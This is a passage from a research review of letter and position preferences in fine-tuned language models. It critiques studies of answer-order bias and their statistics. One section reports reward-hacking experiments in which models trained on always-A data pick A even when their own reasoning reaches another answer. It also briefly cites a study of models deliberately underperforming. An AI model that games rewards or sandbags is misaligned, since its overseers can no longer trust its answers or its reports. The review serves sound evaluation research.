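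The swings were largest in science and mathematics, where the 7B model was weakest. Its original score of 43.8% rose to 61.6% when the correct answers were all under A and fell to 33.5% when they were all under D, and the mean change was 10.3 points. In the social sciences, where it originally scored 62.5%, the mean change was 6.8 points. Near-ties between options would produce this pattern, but the humanities had a smaller mean change than the social sciences even though the model scored lower on them.

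### Do the training labels explain the preference?

Xue and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning data, partly because the mean change was smaller on CommonsenseQA, where each of the five letters is correct for 19.4% to 20.4% of the training questions. But a model that gets 80% of the questions right has less room to change. Dividing the mean change by the original error rate roughly corrects for this. For the 7B model, the result is still lower on CommonsenseQA, at about 7% against 17% on MMLU. For the 13B model, it is higher on CommonsenseQA, at 15% against 9%, even though the labels there are better balanced. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this, because the 13B model's accuracy moved by about five points under both B and C, and the standard error of an accuracy on this test is about one point.

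The direction of the preference is a bigger problem for this explanation. The next table compares each letter's share of the MMLU training answers with the change in accuracy when all the correct answers move to that letter. It includes the runs with the longer target, which is the letter followed by the option's text.

| Letter | Share of training answers | 7B, letter | 13B, letter | 7B, letter and text | 13B, letter and text |
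|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.2% | +11.1 | −4.4 | −4.9 | −8.4 |
| B | 25.8% | −9.0 | +5.4 | −6.1 | −2.0 |
| C | 26.9% | +3.8 | −2.9 | +4.5 | −1.9 |
| D | 25.1% | −6.8 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +10.1 |

When trained on the bare letter, the 7B model did best under A, the rarest label, followed by C, D and B. The 13B model, trained on the same questions, had the reverse order. Adding the option's text to the target turned the 7B model's gain under A into a loss. Label frequencies are the same in all four runs, so they can't explain why the runs differ. They may still contribute a little, since three of the four runs lost accuracy under A.

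Xue and colleagues point out that the 13B model favoured B on MMLU and avoided it on CommonsenseQA. B is not a rare answer in either training set, so the cause could be the questions themselves, the number of options or the course of training. They give one figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so we can't rule out that two runs on identical data would differ just as much.

Their other evidence is that a training run on shuffled data greatly reduced the preference. As they describe it, they took a fraction 1/K! of the training questions and included each in all K! orders, keeping the dataset the same size. For MMLU, this means about 4,160 different questions instead of 99,842, each shown 24 times with its correct answer under every letter. This balances the labels and gives the model practice in binding, but it also makes memorising a letter for each question useless,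 which could itself have reduced the preference.

### When the skew is large

Training labels do seem to matter when they are very uneven. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) compares models trained on two-option questions with models trained on ten-option questions, using reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. All the models then answered ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the correct answers spread evenly over A to J. The researchers drew eight answers to each question and counted how often the models chose each letter.

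After training on questions with two options, both a Qwen and a Llama model chose A and B disproportionately often. After training on questions with ten, their answers were spread almost evenly. The original models fell in between. In the two-option training set, the letters C to J are never correct, which is a far stronger skew than in MMLU. The result therefore fits the frequency explanation, which predicts a large effect when the skew is this strong. However, A and B were also the first two positions, so the models may have learned to choose options at the top of the list.

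In the MIT master's thesis *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, Wang (2024) fine-tuned models with LoRA and found that both balancing the training data and adding more of it raised test accuracy. Accuracy was highest when the training and test data had the same distribution. This doesn't show whether balancing removed a preference, because a model that favours B does well on any test where B is the correct answer more often than the other options. Testing for a preference would require moving the correct answers to different positions.

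### The binding explanation

Xue and colleagues' main hypothesis is weak symbol binding, which they measure by plurality agreement. They compared models trained on the letter alone with models trained on the letter and text, and found that agreement and mean absolute change usually moved in opposite directions. For the 7B model on MMLU, the mean absolute change fell from 7.7 to 4.7 points and agreement rose from 78.9% to 80.5%. For the 13B model, the mean absolute change rose from 3.8 to 5.6 points and agreement fell from 80.5% to 79.8%.

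The two moved in opposite directions in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the comparisons involve only four pairs of trained models. Ten of the comparisons are for MMLU as a whole and its four subject groups, at two model sizes.

A more serious problem is that plurality agreement doesn't measure binding separately from letter preference. In the classifier with a binding strength $\gamma$, suppose that the correct content of a question fits better than every wrong content by $m$, and that A's intercept is higher than the others by $b$. If $\gamma m > b$, the model picks the correct content under any letter. If $\gamma m < b$, it always answers A. Let $s$ be the share of four-option questions on which it always answers A. On a balanced test set, plurality agreement (PPA) and the mean absolute change $\Delta$ are then

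$$\mathrm{PPA} = 1 - \tfrac{3}{4}s, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{3}{8}s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{1 - \mathrm{PPA}}{2}.$$

Doubling $\gamma$ has the same effect on $s$ as halving $b$, and therefore the same effect on both measures. Even if fine-tuning changed only the preference for A and not binding, the measures would still move in opposite directions. Real models don't follow the formula closely. For the 7B model, it predicts a mean change of 10.6 points, but the measured change was 7.7, presumably because some answers change without favouring a particular letter.

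Xue and colleagues also offer a proof of the inverse relation. It uses only K of the K! orders, one for each letter the correct answer can have. Let $r$ be the share of these K orders in which the model is right. If the model was right in the original order, the proof sets the question's bias to $1 - r$ and its agreement to $r$. If the model was wrong, the proof treats all the wrong options as a single answer and sets the bias to $r$ and the agreement to $1 - r$. Bias and agreement add up to one in both cases, whatever the model does internally, so the proof relates two ways of counting changed answers and doesn't show how the model connects letters with contents.

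The proof also does not apply to the published figures, because it uses the absolute change on each question, while the published measure averages accuracy over the whole test set before taking the absolute change. A model that guesses at random keeps changing its answers, but the gains and losses cancel, so its mean change under the published measure would be near zero.

A real test of binding would require the model to give the content as well as the letter, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did with the colour of corn. The closest evidence in Xue and colleagues' results is accuracy. If training on the option's text had strengthened the 7B model's binding, the model should have recovered some answers that it knew but had mislabelled. Instead, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.6% to 53.8%. Weak binding may well contribute to the preference, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

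### A preference from random changes to the weights

The preference has at least two other possible sources. Xue and colleagues did not run the test on the original LLaMA2 models, so the models may already have had the preference before fine-tuning. It could also be a side effect of changing the weights at all.

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026), a study of how storing weights in fewer bits affects two small Qwen3 models, gives some evidence for a side effect of this kind. As a control, the researchers added random noise to the weights, about as large as the rounding error from 4-bit storage. They measured the models' lean towards particular letters much as BiasScore does, but from answers instead of probabilities, so a model that always answers A has a lean of 0.75.

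With noise, the lean of the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.07 to 0.19. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had a lean of 0.15 without noise. With noise, its lean was still 0.15 in one random draw but 0.37 in another. These increases occurred even though the noise contained no information about which letters are usually correct.

This is only suggestive evidence about fine-tuning, because the noise also damaged the models. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 38.6% with one draw of the noise and 33.4% with the other, so more of its answers were probably near-ties between options. Fine-tuning normally raises accuracy, which probably makes near-ties rarer. Still, this is a good reason to repeat a fine-tuning run with different random seeds before attributing a preference to the dataset.

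### Sixteen examples per task

Reif and Schwartz studied fine-tuning on a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on tasks from their collection of 279, training a separate set of LoRA weights for each task and prompt on only 16 examples for five epochs. Performance improved considerably, and accuracy became more even across the classes, so the relative standard deviation (RSD) fell. But BiasScore, which measures how far the average probabilities are from uniform, noticeably increased.

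Both can happen because RSD depends only on which label has the highest probability, while BiasScore also depends on how high that probability is. Here is an invented yes/no task, with equal numbers of questions of each kind:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" when "yes" is correct | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "yes" when "no" is correct | 0.51 | 0.40 on 80% of questions, 0.95 on 20% |
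| Accuracy when "yes" is correct | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy when "no" is correct | 0% | 80% |
| RSD | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| BiasScore | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Before fine-tuning, the model always answers "yes", but by a small margin. Afterwards, it gets most of the "no" questions right, but its average probability of "yes" on those questions is still 0.51 because it is now very confident in its remaining mistakes. On the "yes" questions, the average probability of "yes" has risen to 0.95, which accounts for the whole increase in BiasScore. The model's average probabilities are therefore further from uniform, even though it has become a much better classifier.

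Cross-entropy training encourages this kind of confidence. A model that already gets all 16 examples right can still lower its loss by raising the probabilities of the correct labels. The examples may also be unbalanced. Sixteen examples drawn at random from an evenly split yes/no task have only about a one in five chance of including eight of each label. Reif and Schwartz didn't separate these causes, and they read the increase as a sign of subtler bias. Such bias could matter on harder questions, but a higher BiasScore doesn't mean the model gives more wrong answers.

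The same pattern appeared in released models. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, had a lower RSD than their base versions but often a higher BiasScore. Llama 2's chat versions may even have been trained on some of the test tasks, since about a fifth of one collection used to fine-tune them comes from the same benchmark as those tasks.

Most of the tasks had meaningful labels such as "yes" and "no". Reif and Schwartz looked separately at 18 tasks with interchangeable labels such as A and B. The models were usually less biased on these 18 than on the full collection, but instruction-tuned models with eight or more worked examples in the prompt were often more biased on them.

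### Base and chat models on long lists

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, conclude that the fine-tuned versions of four models favour early options more than the base versions do. The models had to match a customer's request, such as "I need a new PIN", with one of 54, 77 or 150 intents listed in the prompt. To test for a position preference, they moved the correct intent through every position in the list and recorded the accuracy at each one.

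Their accuracies on the 150-intent list are less consistent. The table compares the dataset's usual order with an order that puts the correct intent first.

| Model | Base, usual order | Base, correct first | Gain | Fine-tuned, usual order | Fine-tuned, correct first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 26% | 23 | 12% | 51% | 39 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8% | 46% | 38 | 2% | 18% | 16 |
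| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 36% | 16 | 37% | 63% | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 41% | 77% | 36 | 39% | 68% | 29 |

The fine-tuned version gained more than the base version in two models and less in the other two. The Llama 2 13B comparison is particularly hard to interpret because the fine-tuned version got only 2% right in the usual order, not far above the chance rate of 0.7%.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on labelled questions. Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained no models themselves, and the released chat and instruct models differ from their base versions in everything the developers did after pretraining, which can include both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences. They suggest that these stages expose the models to human habits, such as favouring early options, but they didn't test this. The prompt also numbered the intents in order, so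 a preference for the first position could equally be a preference for "Label 1".

Whatever the cause, the order of the intents clearly mattered. Sorting them by similarity to the request, with the most similar first, raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 37% to 49%. The sorting put the correct intent in the top ten for about a third of the requests, compared with 7% for a random order. Some Llama 2 models did better with the most similar intents last, which suggests that they favour the end of the list. Llama 3 8B's preference for intents early in the list was stronger with 150 intents than with 54, but the two lists also cover different subjects.

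### Fine-tuned models that depend less on order

Other fine-tuned models depend less on order than their base versions. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each candidate label instead of writing text. Four of them are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The researchers gave each model 2,000 images from each of four collections, with 20 to 100 candidate labels listed in three random orders. The fine-tuned models gave the same answer in all three orders on 66% to 80% of the images, compared with 55% and 57% for the base models.

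Better knowledge is unlikely to explain much of this improvement, because accuracy changed little. On everyday photos, for example, the base models scored 60% and 62%, and the fine-tuned models 63% to 64%. Part of the improvement may come from removing the letters, because the researchers had the base models choose between letters but ran the fine-tuned models with the developers' own code, which scores the labels directly. One of the fine-tuned models also repeats the prompt and another uses two label orders, which could make their answers steadier regardless of their training. The other two, both made from Qwen, gave the same answer in all three orders on 73% and 80% of samples.

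*Maya a1* reports a similar improvement in one test of a smaller decision model. Fine-tuning cut its flip rate from 31.7% to 2.4% on 82 hardware questions. On 106 sentiment questions, the rate rose from 1.9% to 2.8%, a difference of one question.

Agreement between orders can change without a change in the model's preference for a label or position. In the noise experiment by Khan and colleagues, one draw raised the smaller model's flip rate from 42% to 58% while its lean towards particular letters stayed at 0.15. Agreement could also rise without the preference weakening, if fine-tuning makes a model undecided less often but it still favours the same option whenever it is undecided.

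Wongso and colleagues also found a very strong preference for the first option in a current commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They showed it four nearly identical descriptions of a place and asked which one appears word for word in a public dataset. It picked the first option in 97% of queries, although the researchers put the original text in each position equally often. Jev-1.14, another commercial decision model, picked the first option in 51%. The descriptions gave the models very little basis for choosing, so these figures are close to what we would expect if the question had no right answer. We can't tell from them whether fine-tuning caused the preference.

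### A shuffle that leaves the correct letter in place

Kansal and Jha (2026) report in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* that shuffling the answer options barely affected their fine-tuned medical models. They trained Qwen3 14B on questions with written-out reasoning, built from a database of medical facts. On 3,675 questions, shuffling lowered accuracy from 75.95% to 74.91% for the version with only supervised fine-tuning, and from 83.62% to 82.45% for the version that also had reinforcement learning. They conclude that their models rely on the content rather than the order of the options.

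But they shuffled only the wrong options, "keeping the correct answer choice constant". If this means that the correct answer kept its letter, as it appears to, the test can't detect a label preference, because a model that always answers B would get the same score before and after. In the planet question, Venus, Earth and Mars would change places while Mercury stayed under B.

The same applies to a model that works out some of the answers and falls back on a favourite letter for the rest. Its accuracy depends on how often that letter is correct, which this shuffle never changes. The shuffle can still change the model's answers to individual questions, for example by moving a tempting wrong option to the favoured letter. On other questions it moves such an option away, so the gains and losses should roughly cancel over a large test.

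The drops of about one point amount to 38 and 43 questions, and suggest only that the arrangement of the wrong options has little effect on accuracy. Kansal and Jha compare these drops with the 4 to 6 points that other researchers measured for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on different medical questions. They also give no shuffled score for the original Qwen3 model, so the test doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed its sensitivity to order. Moving the correct answers to each letter in turn, before and after training, would show whether the model favors certain letters or positions and whether fine-tuning changed that preference.

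### How newer models compare

LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and newer models of a similar size show smaller gaps between their best and worst letters. Li and colleagues reported this gap for each model in their answer-moving test on MMLU. By the same measure, the LLaMA2 models that Xue and colleagues fine-tuned on the bare letter had gaps of 20.1 and 9.8 points. The table gives the gaps for some of the newer models, tested with no worked examples in the prompt.

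| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, which their results only partly support. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, had the largest gap when it answered directly, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had nearly twice the gap of the 8-billion-parameter one. Reasoning reduced the gap more consistently than size did, although it didn't help GPT-5.2.

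These released models were tested without their base versions, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from fine-tuning. For a developer who plans to fine-tune one of them to answer with only a letter, the direct-answer column is the better starting point, because that training removes the reasoning step.

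## Training data in which the correct answer is always first

Putting every correct answer in the same place is a cleaner test of whether answer placement causes a preference than using mildly uneven labels. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, using multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always A. They trained their models by reinforcement learning, so the results don't transfer directly to supervised fine-tuning.

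### The always-A experiment

Mishra and colleagues started from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and had GPT-4.1 mini write three wrong options for each, based on common mistakes in the working. This gave 1,266 training questions. In the position-confounded version, the correct option was always A. The control version used the same questions and options but shuffled the correct option among the four letters. Every label in the position-confounded version is right, so a check for labelling errors would find none.

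The ten models trained in the experiment were five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama 3 models from 1 to 8 billion, and two sizes of Gemma 3. All date from 2024 or 2025 and are small by the standards of late 2026. The design called for LoRA training with three random seeds, then a test on 135 unseen questions with the correct answers in random positions. The option letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the experiment can't separate a preference for A from a preference for the first option.

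Training had three stages. The models first answered with only a letter, then with a letter followed by reasoning, and finally with reasoning followed by a letter, which was also the test format. They earned separate rewards for the right letter and the right format, but none for sound reasoning. The order of the stages may matter because in the first two, a model has to choose a letter before writing any working. A small model can rarely solve a word problem that way, so always answering A earned the most reward in those stages.

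### What should carry over to supervised fine-tuning

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each question and compares their rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the calculation. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

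Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

The confound should carry over from the simple classifier to language models. When the correct answer is always A, both GRPO's correctness reward and the supervised loss on a single letter depend only on whether the model answers A. Once the model reliably answers A, the training signal fades in both cases, because the supervised gradient vanishes, as it does in the simple classifier, and more and more GRPO groups have equal rewards.

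The size of the effect may differ between GRPO and supervised training. GRPO can only reinforce answers the model already gives, and it has no effect on a question the model gets right in every sample. Supervised training raises the probability of A from any starting point, including on questions the model usually gets right, so it might teach strong models a shortcut that they don't learn under GRPO.

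The reasoning results are even harder to apply to supervised fine-tuning. If the target is only a letter, there is no reasoning to inspect, and if it includes a worked solution, training would keep teaching the maths even if the final letter were always the same.

### How far accuracy fell

After training on data in which the correct answer was always A, Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 94% of the test questions and got 31% right. After training with shuffled answers, it answered A on 26% and got 82% right. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered A on 99% of the questions and got 26% right after always-A training, compared with 33% and about 67% after shuffled training. In models like these, the share of A answers rose rapidly during always-A training, so the preference for A wasn't simply left over from pretraining.

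The control matters because a model can collapse onto one letter without this confound. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026), a study of making models perform worse in a believable way, a Qwen student model collapsed onto D and two Llama students onto A, although their teacher had used the letters fairly evenly, from 22% for D to 32% for A. In the maths experiment, the control models had the same questions and the same kind of training but did not collapse as the other two models did, so the placement of the answers is by far the most likely cause of the collapse there.

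The mixture model from the section on reordering tests fits both collapses. It assumes that a model answers a share $k$ of the questions from their content and picks A on the rest. A 94% share of A answers then gives

$$1 - 0.75k = 0.94, \quad k = 0.08, \quad \text{accuracy} = 0.08 + \frac{0.92}{4} = 0.31,$$

which is exactly what Llama 3.1 8B scored. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, $k$ is about 0.01 and the predicted accuracy is 26%, also as measured.

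These matches are less impressive than they look, because a model that answers A 94% of the time on a balanced test can't score above 31%. It earns 25 points from the questions whose answer is A, and its other answers can add at most six. If it chose those other answers at random, it would score 25%. Llama reached the maximum, which suggests it was nearly always right when it gave another letter, but 6% of 135 questions is only about eight answers per run.

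The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and low A-rates under the same reward. One possible reason is that, under GRPO, a model that already solves most of the questions on every draw has little to gain from the shortcut. But ability can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B could reach 82% and still collapsed. Mishra and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible.

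Differences in pretraining might contribute. In experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions where none of the shortcuts worked, although the two share an architecture. Greater skill can also make a model more likely to learn a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on prompts with misleading cues about when to use a tool. The agents picked up the shortcut only if they had already learned to use the tool reliably. Always answering A requires no such skill, so even the weakest model can learn to do it.

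### Right number, wrong letter

Some models worked out the correct number but still selected A. One question was how much more juice box C costs than juice box B, given that A costs $4, B costs $5 more than A, and C costs $7 more than A. Answer options A to D were 3, 4, 1 and 2. After always-A training, Qwen2.5 3B correctly wrote that B costs $9, C costs $11 and the difference is $2, but then answered A, which was 3. The options don't appear in its reasoning, so the error came after the arithmetic, when the model should have matched 2 to option D.

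Mishra and colleagues counted these mismatches in two ways. A numeric check compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. The other method uses GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether the reasoning supports the correct solution. An answer counts as a mismatch only if the reasoning passes and the selected option is wrong. The table gives mismatches as a percentage of all test answers for seven of the ten models, with the numeric check first and the judge second.

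| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | After retraining on shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2 / 11.4 | 28.6 / 42.7 | 17.8 / 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 / 5.7 | 19.3 / 65.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 10.1 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 / 9.3 | 6.2 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 / 2.2 | 15.6 / 29.1 | 1.2 / 11.1 |
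| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7 / 31.1 | 9.9 / 26.9 | 5.4 / 28.6 |

The numeric check is stricter than a judge because it requires the correct number in the expected place. If the juice-box reasoning had ended with "so the closest option is 3", the check would have read the 3 and recorded a reasoning failure, even though a judge could still have accepted the working above it.

The judge may also be too generous. About 33% of the Qwen2.5 1.5B control's answers were wrong, and the judge found sound reasoning behind a third of these errors (11.4% of all answers), even though the control was not trained to override its own working. The numeric check found almost no such cases. In Gemma 3 1B, the judge found slightly fewer mismatches after always-A training than after shuffled training, so its count for that model provides little evidence about the shortcut.

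Even so, mismatches became much more common in several models by both methods. Among Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from about 3% to 23% by the numeric check and from 12% to 42% by the judge.

The Qwen2.5 3B row calls for some caution because at least one of its published spreads over seeds must be wrong. The spread is listed as 0.020 for all of the row's always-A and retrained figures, including a retrained average of 0.000, but a rate that can't be negative can't average zero and vary by that much. The row may rest on fewer than three runs.

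### Whether the models lost the ability or bypassed it

$k$ measures only how often the selected letter depends on the content, so a $k$ of 0.08 doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B had lost nearly all its maths ability. A model that solves every problem and then always answers A has a $k$ of zero, the same as a model that can't add.

The mismatches give a rough estimate of the ability that $k$ misses. About 75% of the test questions have an answer other than A. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right letter on some of these, about 6% of the whole test, and reached the right answer but chose the wrong letter on another 16% (by the numeric check) or 29% (by the judge). If its correct choices came from correct reasoning, it solved between 29% and 47% of the questions whose answer wasn't A. That is far more than 8%, but well short of the control's 82%.

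Llama seems to have bypassed part of its ability and either lost or stopped using another part. When the correct answer was always A, inaccurate working followed by A received the same reward as a correct solution, so training did nothing to keep the working accurate.

A model that always answers A gets about 75% of a balanced test wrong. For Qwen2.5 3B, the judge found correct reasoning behind wrong choices on 66% of the test, which suggests that the model bypassed correct reasoning in almost all of its errors. The numeric check put the figure at only 19%. The conclusion for this model therefore depends heavily on which measure is closer to the truth, and having people check a sample of its reasoning would help settle this.

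### Transfer to other questions

The preference for A also appeared on questions unrelated to maths word problems. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, ten each from high school biology, high school chemistry, college computer science, formal logic and management. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered A on 72% to 80% of them after always-A training, compared with 24% to 32% after shuffled training. One run of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 34% to 82%, and one run of Llama 3.2 3B reached 74%. With 50 questions, a rate near 77% has a standard error of about six points, so increases this large are well beyond sampling noise. The test is too small, however, to compare subjects or detect a mild preference.

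They also tried a prompt with an obvious right answer. It asked for help choosing a career, and the two options were earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. They sampled each model 50 times with the harmful option under A and 50 times with it under B. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 1.5B, the most affected model, chose the harmful option.

| Version of Qwen2.5 1.5B | Harmful option under A | Harmful option under B |
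|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 0% |
| Shuffled training | 4% | 0% |
| Always-A training | 84% | 0% |
| Always-A, then retrained | 70% | 0% |

If training had given the model a tendency to choose the harmful option, it should have still chosen that option when it was moved to B. It didn't, so the 84% reflects a tendency to choose either the label A or the first position. In one published sample, the model named the harmful option first and then called it "morally reprehensible", so the reasoning came too late to influence the choice.

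Sampling this single prompt 50 times measures how consistently the model responds to that wording, not how it would respond to other dilemmas. Qwen2.5 3B chose the harmful option under A 26% of the time, up from 4%, while most of the larger Qwen and Llama models stayed near zero.

### Retraining on shuffled answers

Mishra and colleagues then trained the always-A models for another 200 steps on the shuffled version of the questions. Some returned close to the level of the controls, but others, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, kept part of the preference.

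Recovery was weaker outside maths. Two of the three retrained Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still answered A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and two Llama 3.2 3B runs did so on 76% and 72%. On the career prompt, Qwen2.5 1.5B's harmful choices fell from 84% to 70%, but the 95% intervals (71% to 92% and 56% to 81%) overlap considerably. A developer who checked only maths accuracy could conclude too early that a model had recovered.

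GRPO's sampling may explain some of the slow recovery. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.99 on every question, and GRPO draws eight answers at a time. All eight are A in 92% of groups. If the correct answer is C, none of those eight earns a reward for correctness, so every advantage from that reward is zero, and training can't reinforce C until the model happens to sample it.

Supervised fine-tuning wouldn't have this problem. On the same question, the gradient is strongest when the model gives C almost no probability, so a few shuffled questions should already weaken the preference for A. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports loosely related evidence that supervised fine-tuning on bar exam questions gradually reduced Llama models' letter preferences, including Llama 3's preference for D. But a shortcut learned from always-A training might be harder to remove than these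 preferences, which the models had before fine-tuning.

### The answer in the first sentence

The classic supervised version of this experiment is *Look at the First Sentence* (2020). Ko, Lee and colleagues studied extractive question answering, in which a model is given a question and marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage. From the 87,599 training questions in SQuAD, a standard dataset based on Wikipedia passages, they kept the 28,263 whose answer was in the first sentence. As a control, they drew the same number of questions at random. They trained three models on each set and tested them on the ordinary development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence.

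The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit when the marked text overlaps with the correct answer.

| Model | Random sample | First sentence only | Of which: answer in first sentence | Of which: answer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 | 87.2 | 16.8 |

BERT scored as well on first-sentence questions as the control did overall, and almost nothing on the rest.

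The biased questions themselves were suitable for training. When Ko and colleagues cut each training passage down to its first sentence, BERT's score on full passages recovered from 37.5 to 81.2. The questions and answers were unchanged, but the training passages no longer included later sentences that never contained the answer. Keeping the whole passage but shuffling its sentences worked about as well (81.9).

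Restricting the training answers to a later sentence also lowered BERT's score, but the loss was smaller further into the passage. BERT scored 43.1 when all the training answers were in the second sentence, 52.9 for the third and 58.0 for the fourth. Ko and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to sentence boundaries, which vary more between passages further down, making "the fourth sentence" a less exact location. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, training only on first-sentence answers cut BERT's score from 69.9 to 28.0, although the biased training set was also smaller.

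These results concern position alone, because a passage has no option letters. The models also chose a location in the passage directly, and Ko and colleagues expected models that write out their answers to be less affected by position.

### Supervised training of newer models

A model that generates its answers can learn the same kind of shortcut. In *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one such model, FlanT5-large, on 500 examples from each of several datasets. One of them, MuTual, resembles a multiple-choice task, since the model is given four candidate replies to a conversation and has to produce the right one. In the training examples, the right reply closely matched the beginning of the list.

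On a measure of overlap with the correct reply, the fine-tuned model scored 93.9 on test items with the same pattern as its training data and 38.9 on the others, up from 25.4 and 21.3 before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model never chose the correct reply when it was one of the last two. They didn't train a comparison model on 500 examples with the correct answers spread evenly across positions, so some of the gap could come from other differences between the two groups of test items.

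In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) fine-tuned eight models as retrievers, which rank documents by their relevance to a query. They trained four versions of each model on about 41,000 examples, with the relevant passage always at the beginning of the document, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly across positions. All eight models favoured the position most common in their training data. For example, on passages near the start, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.67 when trained on beginnings and 0.42 when trained on ends. On passages far into the text, it scored 0.41 and 0.70 respectively.

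Some of these models favored the end of a document before fine-tuning, and training on beginnings reversed this. Yu and colleagues also show how an ordinary benchmark can reward the shortcut. On FEVER, where most of the relevant text comes early, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.49, compared with 0.36 for those trained evenly across positions.

Together, the supervised studies make it likely that always-A data would also produce a strong preference under supervised fine-tuning. They don't show how strong that preference would be for option letters in a current model, or whether it would spread to unrelated questions.

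### Weaker confounds

Few real datasets put every correct answer in the same position, but some strongly favor certain positions. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions, it put the correct answer under B or C about 80% of the time in each of the three resulting datasets. If B and C split that 80% equally, and A and D split the rest equally, the best constant prediction would have about 14% lower loss than a uniform guess. The corresponding reduction for the MMLU training set is only 0.2%, which gives a model much less incentive to learn answer positions. Some developers guard against this shortcut by shuffling the options. *WildSci* (2026), which applies GRPO to multiple-choice science questions, reshuffles them on every pass through the data.

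Shortcuts that appear in only some of the training examples have less predictable effects. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples for three Llama 3 models. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from examples of better and worse responses. In one setting, the pattern was that answers came from the last 70% of a passage. Raising the share of examples with this pattern from 10% to 90% lowered average accuracy from 43.9% to 32.0% with supervised fine-tuning, but only from 30.5% to 30.1% with DPO.

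In a closer parallel to always answering A, the planted examples all had the target "no answer". Supervised fine-tuning fell from 46.5% to 10.8%, KTO from 30.7% to 20.0% and DPO from 30.9% to 28.4%. The supervised models also made three passes over the data instead of one, with a learning rate four to seven times as high. They may have fallen the most because this extra training taught them the pattern more thoroughly, rather than because supervised training is the most vulnerable of the three.

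Another pattern used maths problems whose answers all lay between 1 and 5. As the share of these planted examples increased from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning rose from 53.8% to 64.3%, while KTO's fell from 80.0% to 75.1% and DPO's from 78.7% to 77.9%. A skew in the training data is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut, but its size alone doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

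## Answers remembered from training or read off the question's wording

A model with no preference for any letter or position can still answer a question correctly without working it out. It may have memorized the answer during training, or it may have learned that correct options tend to be worded in a certain way. Reordering the options doesn't expose either shortcut, unless the model memorized only the answer's letter.

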